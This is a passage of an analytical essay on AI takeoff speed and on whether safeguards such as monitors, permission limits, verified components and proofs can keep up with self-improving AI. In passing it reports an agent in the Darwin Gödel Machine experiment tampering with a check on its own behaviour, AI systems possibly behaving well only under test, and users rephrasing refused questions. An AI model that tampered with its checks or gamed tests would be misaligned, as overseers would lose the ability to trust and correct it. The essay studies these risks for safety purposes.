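Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expected very rapid change but disagreed with Yudkowsky. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, starts from the idea that it is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore probably build a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI first. That version would already transform the world, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power as the extremely capable AI would. The extremely capable AI would then arrive in a world full of systems nearly as good.

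People call this view "slow takeoff", but the name is misleading because the view implies that more will happen sooner. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano defines a takeoff as slow if the economy doubles within a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An economy growing at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be extraordinarily fast.

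He thought the disagreement was mostly about what happens before anyone builds a very powerful AI. He expected weaker systems to have changed the world radically by then, while his opponents thought something would make weaker systems far less useful.

Yudkowsky had described one such possibility in 2008. If each neutron in a reactor leads to 0.9994 more, the reaction dies out, while at 1.0006 it keeps growing. An engineer could turn one reactor into the other with small adjustments, but they behave completely differently. An AI just below the point where it could sustain its own improvement might likewise look unimpressive beside one just above it.

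This is a good reason not to assume that smooth causes have smooth effects, but it applies better to a machine working alone than to one working with people. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a gradual takeoff in which successive AI systems do more and more of the research. Human researchers keep the work going while the machines are too weak to do so alone, so the machines need not cross the threshold on any single day. In 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the original essay at length. World output has not yet doubled within a four-year period, so Christiano's test remains open.

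A continuous path gives people visible warnings and lets them try out each safeguard on a system only slightly weaker than the next one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for this path on safety grounds. Trying out safeguards this way would help against the strength claim as long as failures also appear gradually. It would help less if a system became able to recognise a test and behave well until it ended, because the results might look better just as the danger increased.

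Christiano's path might still be too fast for the institutions that have to act on the warnings. Suppose a law takes three years to draft, pass and put into force, and the economy doubles between 2030 and 2034 and then doubles every year. A law proposed at the start of 2030 would take effect in an economy about 1.7 times as large. A law proposed at the start of 2034 would take effect in an economy eight times as large, and the AI systems driving the growth would presumably have changed even more. Lawmakers would have had four years of warning by then, but they could keep up only if they had used that time to set up a quicker procedure, such as an agency that could inspect systems and halt their release without a new law each time.

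Christiano's argument therefore weakens the speed claim without refuting it. If he is right, constraints are unlikely to fail before anyone knows there is a problem, but it is still quite possible that they will fail while people are discussing what to do about it.

### Automated research without a single agent

Drexler, who had proposed the sealed laboratory in 1986, later offered a different picture of what would improve. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) suggested looking at how people actually produce AI systems, whereas most writers had imagined a superintelligence as a single mind pursuing goals. People produce AI systems through research and development, which consists of tasks they can automate one by one.

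*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of workshop slides, says that automating AI research would lead to "Recursive technology improvement". One system might propose a new design, another might write the code, and others might train and test the result. The technology would get better at producing better technology, even though none of these systems rewrote itself or wanted to become more intelligent. Drexler called the outcome comprehensive AI services, the ability to develop a new service for any task that people want done.

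In a 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that using automated services to develop AI was the short path to superintelligence. He thought these services could shorten the time between generations of AI systems as much as a self-improving agent could, and perhaps more, because developers could begin before they knew how to build such an agent. His argument therefore doesn't rebut the claim that an intelligence explosion would be fast.

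Dividing the work among separate services matters more for the strength claim, because it gives people more places to apply constraints. *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research* (Lee, 2021) describes each service as producing bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A system that writes training code could have a fixed budget and no access to the tests. The system that tests the result could come from another company and have no way to change the code. A person could approve each new model before anyone used it, and an engineer could replace one faulty service without shutting down the rest. If a single agent did all the work, people would have to rely much more on the agent's goals and on their ability to contain it.

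In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, one agent tampered with a check on its own behaviour, which it could not have done if the check had been a separate service. Separation helps less when the services share a flaw. If a company built its coding and testing systems from the same language model, both might miss the same mistake, even if neither was plotting anything.

A more basic objection is that people want agents. Handing a whole project to one system is more convenient than supervising forty, and Vinge's argument about competition suggests that companies will remove boundaries that slow them down. Drexler allowed for agents, but he saw them as products of the technology rather than what drives it. *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, in which he reconsidered the report in light of language models, kept the idea of general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of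 services. Developers have since built many agents that plan and carry out long tasks. This is compatible with his account of how AI develops, but it suggests that bounded services are more a choice people would have to defend than something they will get automatically.

### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the most thorough case against rapid growth in machine intelligence. He accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that they would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs very good evidence, and he argues that its defenders don't have it.

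Chalmers supported his premise by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, so intelligence is not the same as design ability. It also isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

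Thorstad also criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine's intelligence might keep doubling in less and less time. Bostrom started by assuming that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But companies kept the number of transistors on a chip doubling from 1971 to 2014 only by spending far more on research, because each unit of research achieved about an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971.

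Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty approved drugs for each billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they got less than one. He thinks machines would face the same difficulty, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works on them.

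Diminishing returns are a serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but they don't rule one out on their own. A better or cheaper AI system adds to the labour available for research, so progress might speed up even as each improvement becomes harder to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out when such gains outweigh the growing difficulty. Ord shows that even shrinking gains can add up to a singularity if the rounds of improvement shorten quickly enough.

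Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to avoid. If machines could do nine-tenths of a process instantly but could not speed up the rest, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. This rules out an endless explosion for as long as the bottleneck remains, but it does much less to ensure that a slow safety check can keep up. Suppose a round of AI development takes 180 days, and machines become able to do all of it instantly except for 18 days of experiments. Each round would then take 18 days. A two-month safety check, which used to finish before the next system was ready, would now finish six weeks after, unless the developers agreed to wait.

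He also argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have produced only steady increases in Elo rating, the usual measure of a player's strength. These steady increases are less reassuring than they sound, because a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. Whether progress looks steady or explosive depends on the unit, and somebody trying to restrain a system would care about how often it wins.

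Kirk-Giannini and Davidson replied in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one, better supported by argument and less vulnerable to the objections. They also defend strong growth, using evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model.

Their model assumes that doubling the number of AI researchers roughly doubles the research effort, and a reader challenged this in an online discussion of the paper. If a laboratory copied Ava, a talented engineer, the reader thought a few copies would be very useful, but a company made up entirely of Avas would share all her blind spots, whereas science often advances through disagreement. The reply was that copies could work on different problems and learn different things, while a company that keeps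 hiring people eventually has to accept weaker candidates. Both effects are plausible, and the reader's worry also applies to oversight, since a thousand copies of one reviewer would tend to miss the same faults.

Thorstad comes closest to answering the speed claim. If he is right, superintelligence would emerge more slowly, if at all, and he notes that this would give people more time to learn about AI systems and react to them. He also doubts that such systems would have the extraordinary powers Bostrom attributes to them, which makes the strength claim less urgent. But he doesn't argue that people could restrain a much more capable machine, and his case for slow growth is weakest over the first few rounds of self-improvement. He concedes that diminishing returns may be no great threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and even that much progress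 might defeat a constraint with a small margin of safety.

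## 2017 to 2026: how far the comparison with computer security holds

Computer security specialists are used to constraints that a little progress can defeat. In his 2017 dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Yudkowsky argued that people who build powerful AI should learn to think like these specialists. The dialogue is between a security professional and a philanthropist who can't see why secure software is so much harder to write than other software.

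### Ordinary paranoia and the security mindset

Yudkowsky took the term "security mindset" from the security expert Bruce Schneier and divided it into two skills. The easier one, which he called ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking them. The harder one is reducing the number of assumptions that a system's safety depends on.

His main example is a computer that has to check passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer worries that somebody will read the password file, so he encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. He could hide seven keys in seven places, but an attacker who has found a way to read the disk directly would probably get all seven. A programmer with the security mindset stores only a hash of each password, the result of a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. When a user types a password, the computer repeats the calculation and compares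 the result with the stored hash. The system no longer depends on the file staying secret, though this programmer would still protect it in case somebody found a way to reverse the calculation.

Yudkowsky applied the same idea to self-improvement. He had once suggested measuring how much an AI system improved while it ran overnight, and somebody told him it was unlikely to improve so fast. He replied that nobody should have to guess the speed. Developers could set a limit on improvement and have the system suspend itself at that point until a programmer had checked its progress. He also wanted the system to use only methods an operator had approved, so that safety would not depend on the operator spotting a bad one and pressing a button in time.

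Such a limit directly answers the speed claim, because the checkers get as long as they need whether the improvement takes a month or a millisecond. It has the same effect as making the company in the two-month example wait for its checks, except that the machine enforces the wait. But the limit works only if the measurement is accurate and the system can't get round the suspension, so it doesn't answer the strength claim. A competitor could also leave the limit out.

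### Three points of likeness

The comparison with security rests partly on how an intelligent opponent searches for flaws. Yudkowsky imagined a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of the about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. At a billion random inputs per second, the program would almost certainly not receive a bad one before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understood the program might find one fairly quickly.

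Constraints can fail without a malicious attacker. Yudkowsky thought that any process that selects for particular results could push a system into states its designers never imagined. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, selection for high scores was enough to defeat a check. Yudkowsky also pointed out that an attacker's intelligence doesn't matter if a program has no bad inputs to find.

A second similarity is that defenders learn from failures and then patch the flaws, often slowly. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) gives the example of MD5, a once popular hashing method. Specialists knew of weaknesses in it in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems were still using it in 2020, even though better methods were available.

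The third similarity is that testing alone can't establish safety. Trying a billion of Yudkowsky's inputs every second for a century would cover about 3 × 10¹⁸ of them, almost none of the total. Random tests can give a good estimate of how often a program will fail in ordinary use, but they are much less useful for judging whether somebody could make it fail on purpose.

### What self-improvement adds

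Attackers improve in ordinary computer security too. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann describe in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* how Stuxnet, once among the most sophisticated malicious programs, became a source of techniques for people who could never have written it. But a software company can usually expect much the same kinds of attacker before and after a patch. If the opponent is a self-improving AI system, developers may write a patch against one generation and have to rely on it against the next, which can find flaws its predecessor could not.

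The other difference is that people may not recover from the first serious failure. Suppose a constraint has twenty unknown flaws, and its developers discover each one only when it causes a failure. If each failure sets them back a day, they will have a sound constraint after losing twenty days. But if each has a 10% chance of being a disaster from which nobody recovers, they have only about a 12% chance of surviving to fix all twenty flaws.

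The calculation assumes that all the failures are equally dangerous. On Christiano's gradual path, people would find many of the flaws in weaker systems, where the harm would be easier to repair. The difficult flaws are those that only a very capable system could find, because people can patch them after a failure only if they survive it with enough control to do so.

### Whether training is an opponent

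The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected in 2023 that intuitions from computer security transfer badly to AI training. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt. But Pope thought alignment would be close to solved if a training method gave AI systems good values 99% of the time, because the training algorithm is not an adversary and won't change to make the method less effective.

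Pope acknowledged that chatbot users behave like attackers when they invent prompts to get round the rules, but noted that the chatbot doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards such prompts. He also thought that an AI with good values wouldn't have to withstand every possible attack. Enough pain or exhaustion could make any decent person behave badly, yet we don't conclude that nobody is decent. We expect decent people to avoid such situations, and an AI could do the same. He added that the security mindset would be a terrible way to bring up children.

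One reader replied that even if the training algorithm does not think about the developers' plans, the system it produces might. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an opponent once it existed, and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. They still disagreed about how often training would produce one. The reader thought good values were a small target that most ways of training a system would miss. Pope thought researchers had already made enormous progress in getting models to learn from limited examples what people intended.

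Pope's objection shows that anyone arguing that constraints are fragile needs a reason to expect a misaligned system and can't just assume a hostile one. But training is a search for high scores, and it can exploit a mistake in the scoring even without an adversary. His argument also fits a single round of training better than a long series. If a misaligned system works on its own successor, the developers may have an opponent helping to design the training, even though the algorithm is still neutral.

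### Locks and alarms

Barak thinks detection is more important than prevention where AI is truly dangerous. He quotes his former colleague Butler Lampson, who posed the confinement problem in 1973, as saying that houses are protected from burglary by alarms rather than locks. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can rephrase a refused question until an AI system answers it, and he has to succeed only once. If the developers are looking for suspicious requests, he has to avoid notice every time. For example, if he needs fifty answers and each request has an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, he has about an 8% chance of getting them all unnoticed.

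An alarm can prevent harm only if the response comes in time. Burglars fear alarms because the police may arrive while they are still in the house. Investigators might have weeks to find a person trying to build a weapon, but if an AI system could do its damage in minutes, an alarm would mainly help people work out what had happened. Detection therefore works best when harm happens slowly or the alarm automatically stops the system.

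Barak also wants several layers of defence, each covering holes in the others. Yudkowsky accepted that extra layers can help, but he warned against relying on a stack of weak ones. An amateur might encrypt a message with twenty codes he invented, and an intern at the National Security Agency would break them all in an afternoon. The value of the layers depends on whether they fail independently. If three layers each stop 90% of attacks, one attack in a thousand gets through when their failures are independent, but one in ten gets through when the same attacks defeat all three.

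On the strength claim, Barak argues that a misaligned system's relative power matters more than its absolute power. North Korea is poor and isolated today, but it might rule the world if it were moved back 200 years with its weapons. He thinks people could survive a misaligned superintelligence if aligned ones had more resources. He accepts that a lone superintelligence that wanted to destroy humanity would succeed. His answer therefore depends on whether people can tell which of their systems are aligned, and whether they have enough aligned ones before a misaligned one appears.

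### Permissions and verified components

Peterson and colleagues begin by proposing that each program get only the access it needs for its task, a principle known as least authority. A tax program, for example, could read one company's accounts and produce a tax return, but it couldn't open other files or connect to the internet. However capable the program was, it could exceed these permissions only by exploiting a flaw in the software that enforces them.

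That software therefore has to be exceptionally reliable. Their best example is seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system that controls what other programs can do. Its developers proved mathematically that it is secure, and it withstood a simulated attack by specialists, which Peterson and colleagues say no other software had done. They argue that security of this kind doesn't depend on the attacker's intelligence, so a system that is secure before superhuman AI arrives should remain secure afterwards.

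They also want many AI systems, with different owners and aims, to keep one another in check. They compare this to the American Constitution, whose framers divided power to prevent tyranny without first agreeing on what a perfect ruler would want. But this works only while no system can overpower the rest, and Peterson and colleagues themselves thought that a sudden rise by one system was more likely than a gradual rise by many.

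The case for verified components is stronger, although Peterson and colleagues listed several ways the approach could fail. The computer chip might contain a back door, which no proof about the software would reveal. A secure component can also run an insecure program. In 2016, an attacker took about $60 million worth of digital currency from the DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum network, by exploiting a flaw in the fund's own program. The network itself worked as designed. A machine might also persuade people to give it more permissions. Peterson and colleagues thought people were unlikely to be so gullible, but they couldn't rule it out and suggested experiments to find out.

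Cost may be the biggest obstacle. They report that developers rarely adopt a security measure that makes software even 3% more expensive to run. The most trustworthy chips they could describe would cost at least ten times as much as ordinary ones. Vinge's argument about competition applies to these costs too.

### The undecidability argument

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, tried to show that confinement is impossible even in principle. A journal published their paper in 2021. The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly for every other program. The reasoning goes like this:

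1. Suppose there is a program called Halts that examines any program and always answers correctly whether it will stop.
2. Write a second program, Contrary, that runs Halts on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of what Halts predicts. If the prediction is that Contrary will stop, it runs for ever. If the prediction is that it will run for ever, it stops.
3. Halts is wrong about Contrary either way, so Halts can't exist.
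4. Now suppose there is a program called Harm that always answers correctly whether a program will harm people.
5. Take any program T that can't affect the outside world, and build a new program that runs T and then does something harmful. The new program will harm people if T stops, and won't if T runs for ever.
6. Harm could therefore tell us whether T will stop, for any T. That would make it a version of Halts, so Harm can't exist either.

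Alfonseca and colleagues add that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that nobody could compute whether letting one act would be safe.

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, had used similar reasoning about programs that copy themselves into other programs. He described a virus that runs the virus detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector judges it harmless, so the detector is wrong whatever it decides. But Cohen also wrote that a suitable detector can find any particular virus. For example, if a virus always begins with the line 1234567, a computer can refuse to run any program that begins with that line. The attacker can then change the line to 123456, and the defender needs a new detector.

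### Why it doesn't prove that constraints are fragile

The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible program, but people may still be able to judge the particular program they have. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, is pessimistic about controlling AI but notes this limit. No method can decide for every program whether it will stop, but a program that adds two numbers and prints the answer obviously will.

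The result also depends on a demanding definition of containment. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control that stops a machine when it would do harm and lets it act whenever it would not. Evans notes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a detector can catch every virus if people accept false alarms. Similarly, a control could allow only actions it can show to be safe and block everything else, including some harmless actions.

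The proof also has nothing to do with intelligence. The programs that defeat the detector can be very short and have no intelligence at all. If the theorem showed that people couldn't constrain a superintelligence, it would also show that they couldn't constrain a phone. Alfonseca and colleagues admit that people use their phones every day even though nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war. They doubt that we could be as relaxed about a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it has to rest on something other than the halting problem.

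They considered proving things about a restricted class of programs but rejected the idea, because a machine that could help with epidemics or climate change would need to be much more flexible. But people can leave the machine flexible and restrict what its decisions can do. Suppose an AI system controls a building's heating, and a separate program reduces any setting above 25 degrees to 25. It is easy to prove that the second program will never pass on a higher setting, without predicting what the AI will do. The proof would hold even for a superintelligence, as long as it had no other way to control the heating.

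Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, generalise this approach. They accept that no method can judge every AI system, and propose building systems from parts already proved safe. In one design, a second program, the judge, examines each answer the model produces. If the judge rejects an answer, the system gives a harmless standard one instead, so it never gives a rejected answer. The judge can examine only finished work, so a model that acts repeatedly needs a limit on its number of steps. They say the hard part is writing the judge. One that only has to compare a temperature with 25 is simple, but nobody knows how to write one that recognises every harmful piece of advice.

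In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that a proof about one version of a system gives no assurance about the next. He shows that no method can always determine whether a system known to be safe now will still be safe after it modifies itself. He argues that having one AI supervise another doesn't help, because the supervisor would be just as hard to verify.

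This result is closer to the problem of recursive self-improvement, but it again covers every possible modification. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment. They could therefore stop at each version and refuse any update they couldn't verify. He thinks this would reduce the system's generality or speed. It would certainly mean rejecting some good updates, as Moser and colleagues found for automatic gates. The heating limit would not need a new proof after each update, provided the AI could modify only itself.

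### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification means proving that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. Another program, called a proof checker, confirms every step of the proof. A faulty proof should fail this check, so people don't have to trust whoever wrote it. An AI system could therefore write proofs about other software, and even about its own constraints, without anyone first establishing that the system is honest.

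Proofs about large programs have taken so much expert work that few developers attempted them, but this is changing quickly. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan (2026) gave an AI coding agent whole statements to prove and let it choose its own approach. The agent proved all of them without expert help. In one collection of 318 statements, earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight. A presentation by Lean (2026), the project behind a widely used proof checker, quotes a Microsoft engineer who works on encryption software: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

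This matters for the speed claim because AI has made one kind of check much faster, and more capable systems will probably make it faster still. It also matters for the strength claim because a correct proof covers every input, including those only a superhuman attacker would think of.

Some evidence suggests that the protection is real. In *who watches the watchers*, a programmer describes setting an AI agent to attack lean-zip, a file-compression program with a proof that unpacking a file restores the original. After more than 105 million test runs, the agent had found no memory flaws in the verified code. Outside that code, it found a memory flaw in the software that runs Lean programs and a different kind of flaw in an unverified part of lean-zip.

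The proof checker can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug that made Lean accept a very short bogus proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug. As with Wheeler's second compiler, a second, independently written checker would catch such an error unless both had the same fault.

### When the specification is wrong

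A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, the program can be wrong in the same way and still pass. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), a study of security software written by AI agents, gives an example from FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme that comes in several sizes. One routine always packed two bits of the message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The software passed every proof, and the smallest version also passed its tests. The mistake appeared only when tests compared the larger versions with known correct answers.

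AI systems make this sort of mistake when they write specifications themselves. One task in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) required pairs of numbers with no common factor. An OpenAI model's specification required only that the two numbers not both be even. It would accept 3 and 6, which are both divisible by 3, so a prover could verify a program that gave this wrong answer. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found that when specifications written by the AI model Claude had the wrong meaning, they usually left out a requirement.

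Experts make such mistakes too. Symbolic Software (2026), a company in a public dispute with the makers of a verified encryption library, reported finding two errors in the library's mathematical specification and one in a proof. Attempting a proof sometimes exposes the problem. *KVerus* (2026) describes an AI system that could not complete a proof because the specification lacked two necessary conditions, which a human expert then added. But this happens only when the mistake makes the proof impossible, and a specification that requires too little usually makes the proof easier.

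For encryption, people can at least compare the specification with a published standard. Developers could also write a fairly precise specification for a program that prevents an AI system from connecting to the internet, spending more than a fixed budget or editing its own tests. It is much less clear what they would write for a system that must not manipulate its supervisors. They would need a definition of manipulation that covered methods nobody had thought of yet, and if they left one out, the proof would not reveal it.

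## 2023 to 2026: equations for the speed of self-improvement

Writing a good specification takes time, and so does any other way of checking a powerful system. Since 2023, economists and AI researchers have tried to calculate how much time people would have if AI did most of the work of improving AI. Their models clarify what the speed claim depends on, but nobody has good measurements of the most important quantities.

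### The growth equation

Many of these models come down to one equation, which Ord takes as his starting point (the symbol ^ means "to the power of"):

dA/dt = k × A^r

A is the capability of the AI system, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. The constant k sets the overall pace. The returns exponent, r, determines how strongly present capability raises the rate of improvement. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, so growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time, and the times shrink so quickly that A reaches infinity on a definite date, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense.

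Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. Unless r is exactly 1, the time A needs to reach a given level is (A^(1 − r) − 1) ÷ (1 − r). For A = 32 and r = 0.8, A^0.2 is 2, so the time is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 years. The same calculation gives the other times:

| Level of A | Years at r = 0.8 | Years at r = 1 | Years at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 32 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 6.9 | 3.75 |
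| About a million | 75 | 13.9 | 4.7 |
| Infinity | Never | Never | 5 |

At r = 1.2, A becomes infinite in year 5, while at r = 0.8 it takes 75 years to reach a million. But the first doubling takes eight or nine months at either value, so an observer could hardly tell from it which outcome to expect. In all three cases, A would rise at least 32-fold before a safety law that took six years to pass came into force. Constraints could therefore fall behind well before the cases look very different, even without a singularity.

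The pace, k, can matter more than r. If k were 0.1 per year, every time in the table would be ten times as long. At r = 1.2, A would take 25 years to reach 32, and lawmakers would have 50 years before the singularity. Much of the debate is about whether r is above or below 1, but k is at least as informative for anyone trying to keep constraints up to date over the next few years.

### Where the exponent comes from

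In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of how research produces growth. Ord writes its central equation as:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ accounts for researchers repeating each other's work or getting in each other's way. Doubling the number of researchers doubles progress if λ is 1, but increases it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find, as in Thorstad's fishing pond. If β is 0.5 and the team stays the same size, A's percentage growth rate halves by the time A has quadrupled.

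People can't double the number of human researchers whenever A doubles, but AI might supply its own. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research work it gets out of each computer. With C computers, the amount of AI labour is then L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^λ × A^(1 − β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If the number of computers stays fixed, this is the original growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. The exponent r is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, meaning the extra labour from each improvement outweighs the extra difficulty of finding the next one. For example, if λ is 0.6, r is 1.2 when β is 0.4, but r is 0.8 when β is 0.8.

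In this version, A measures efficiency, not intelligence. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, but the researchers are no more intelligent. Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He treats it as a lower bound on what could happen, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

This lower bound is doubtful if having more researchers is a poor substitute for having abler ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that, under the standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on language models. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) adds that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would arguably have little effect on the world.

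A labour explosion would be much stronger evidence for the speed claim about constraints than for the strength claim. A million copies of a system no cleverer than its supervisors could produce far more work than the supervisors could review, but the supervisors could still understand any single piece of it.

### Growth that never reaches infinity

The equation with A^r is convenient, but nothing guarantees that real progress follows it. Ord therefore considers any rule that links the rate of improvement to present capability, which he writes as dA/dt = f(A). The time needed for a small rise in A is the size of the rise divided by f(A). Adding up all the small rises from the starting level, A₀, gives the time needed to reach infinity:

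t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If f(A) is always positive and this total is finite, there is a singularity at time t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. With r = 1.2 in the example above, the total is 5 years. With r = 1, the total is infinite, so A keeps growing but is finite at every time.

Some rules fall between these cases. If dA/dt = A × log A, the percentage growth rate keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential, but the blow-up condition fails. If A starts at 2 and time is measured in years, A passes a million within three years but is still finite after a thousand. Ord thinks such a rule is plausible if AI researchers learn a little from one another, so that each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of their total number. But only a narrow range of rules behaves like this, and a small amount of duplicated effort could move growth outside that range.

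The range becomes much wider when the model allows for generation time. The equations so far assume that every small gain immediately speeds up the next, but an AI system has to finish helping to build its successor before the successor can help with anything. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a limited number of rounds can fit into any period, and because each adds a finite amount, the total is finite too. A rule that gives a singularity in the continuous model then gives extremely fast growth instead, and Ord concludes that people should expect this by default.

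A singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up without limit. Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. For example, if each round multiplied A by 2^A but the generation times shrank slightly too slowly to have a finite total, there would be no singularity.

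If the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total time grows without limit. There can then be no singularity, however large the gains are. But about 12,000 rounds would fit into the first ten years. From the seventh round onwards, less than three years after the start, each round would be too short for a two-month safety check. Ord's theorem rules out a singularity under these conditions, but it doesn't show that people's constraints will keep up with the improvements.

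It is also hard to tell from early data what kind of growth is under way. Ord notes that capability could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue in that pattern forever without reaching a singularity, though somebody using the standard equation might conclude that one was coming. His conditions for a singularity concern the whole process, so people can't confirm or rule one out from measurements over a limited period unless they already know what rule the growth follows.

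### What keeps generation time up

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring generation time close to zero. An AI agent might rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but a better way of training the underlying model takes months to design. A successor to the machines that make the most advanced chips could take decades. The quick changes affect only a small part of the system, so they probably soon stop producing improvements if the rest stays the same.

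Better software could make training faster. If it halved the training time for every new model, a 90-day run would fall to 45 days, then 22.5, and after eight halvings to about eight hours. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson considered this kind of speed-up in a 2025 report, but Ord notes that they did not suggest it could continue indefinitely. At some point the developers would reach a minimum training time.

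Experiments also cause delays, because researchers often need the result of one before they know what to try next. More researchers can run more experiments at once, but that doesn't help if the experiments have to happen in order. Ho and Whitfill say that even infinitely many researchers like Alec Radford could not make infinite software progress in five minutes.

In the scenario Ord describes, progress begins as exponential growth at the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, generation time falls and the growth rate rises. When generation time can fall no further, progress settles into a much faster exponential and eventually levels off. It might level off well below the limits of intelligence if developers run short of training data or have got as much as they can from silicon chips or neural networks.

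Even a one-time speed-up could be dangerous. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and the speed never rose again, people would face a decade of ordinary progress every year. He suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

### Estimates of the returns

Published estimates can be confusing because researchers use the letter r for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the exponent 1 + λ − β, but many others use it for the ratio λ/β. Both are above 1 when λ is greater than β, so either one shows whether growth would be explosive, but their values differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1.5 means that every doubling of research effort eventually produces one and a half doublings of software efficiency.

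Ege Erdil and colleagues in 2024, and Eth and Davidson in 2025, used the history of software to estimate the returns to research. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, both studies suggest that progress would slow down if research effort stayed the same. An explosion would therefore need AI to add to that effort. Eth and Davidson argued that fully automating the research could add enough effort to make progress accelerate.

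Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, built on that work. They estimated the ratio of growth in software efficiency to growth in research effort, then adjusted it for shortages of computing power and for AI becoming smarter over time. They put the ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Doubling research effort would raise efficiency by about a third at the bottom of that range and twelvefold at the top. They estimated a chance of about 60% that progress would accelerate for at least a while after the initial speed-up from automation.

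Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, made their own estimates using the number of published papers as a measure of research effort. Their central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models, but the uncertainty was so large that the true values could easily be below 1. Counting papers also misses ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to computer vision research.

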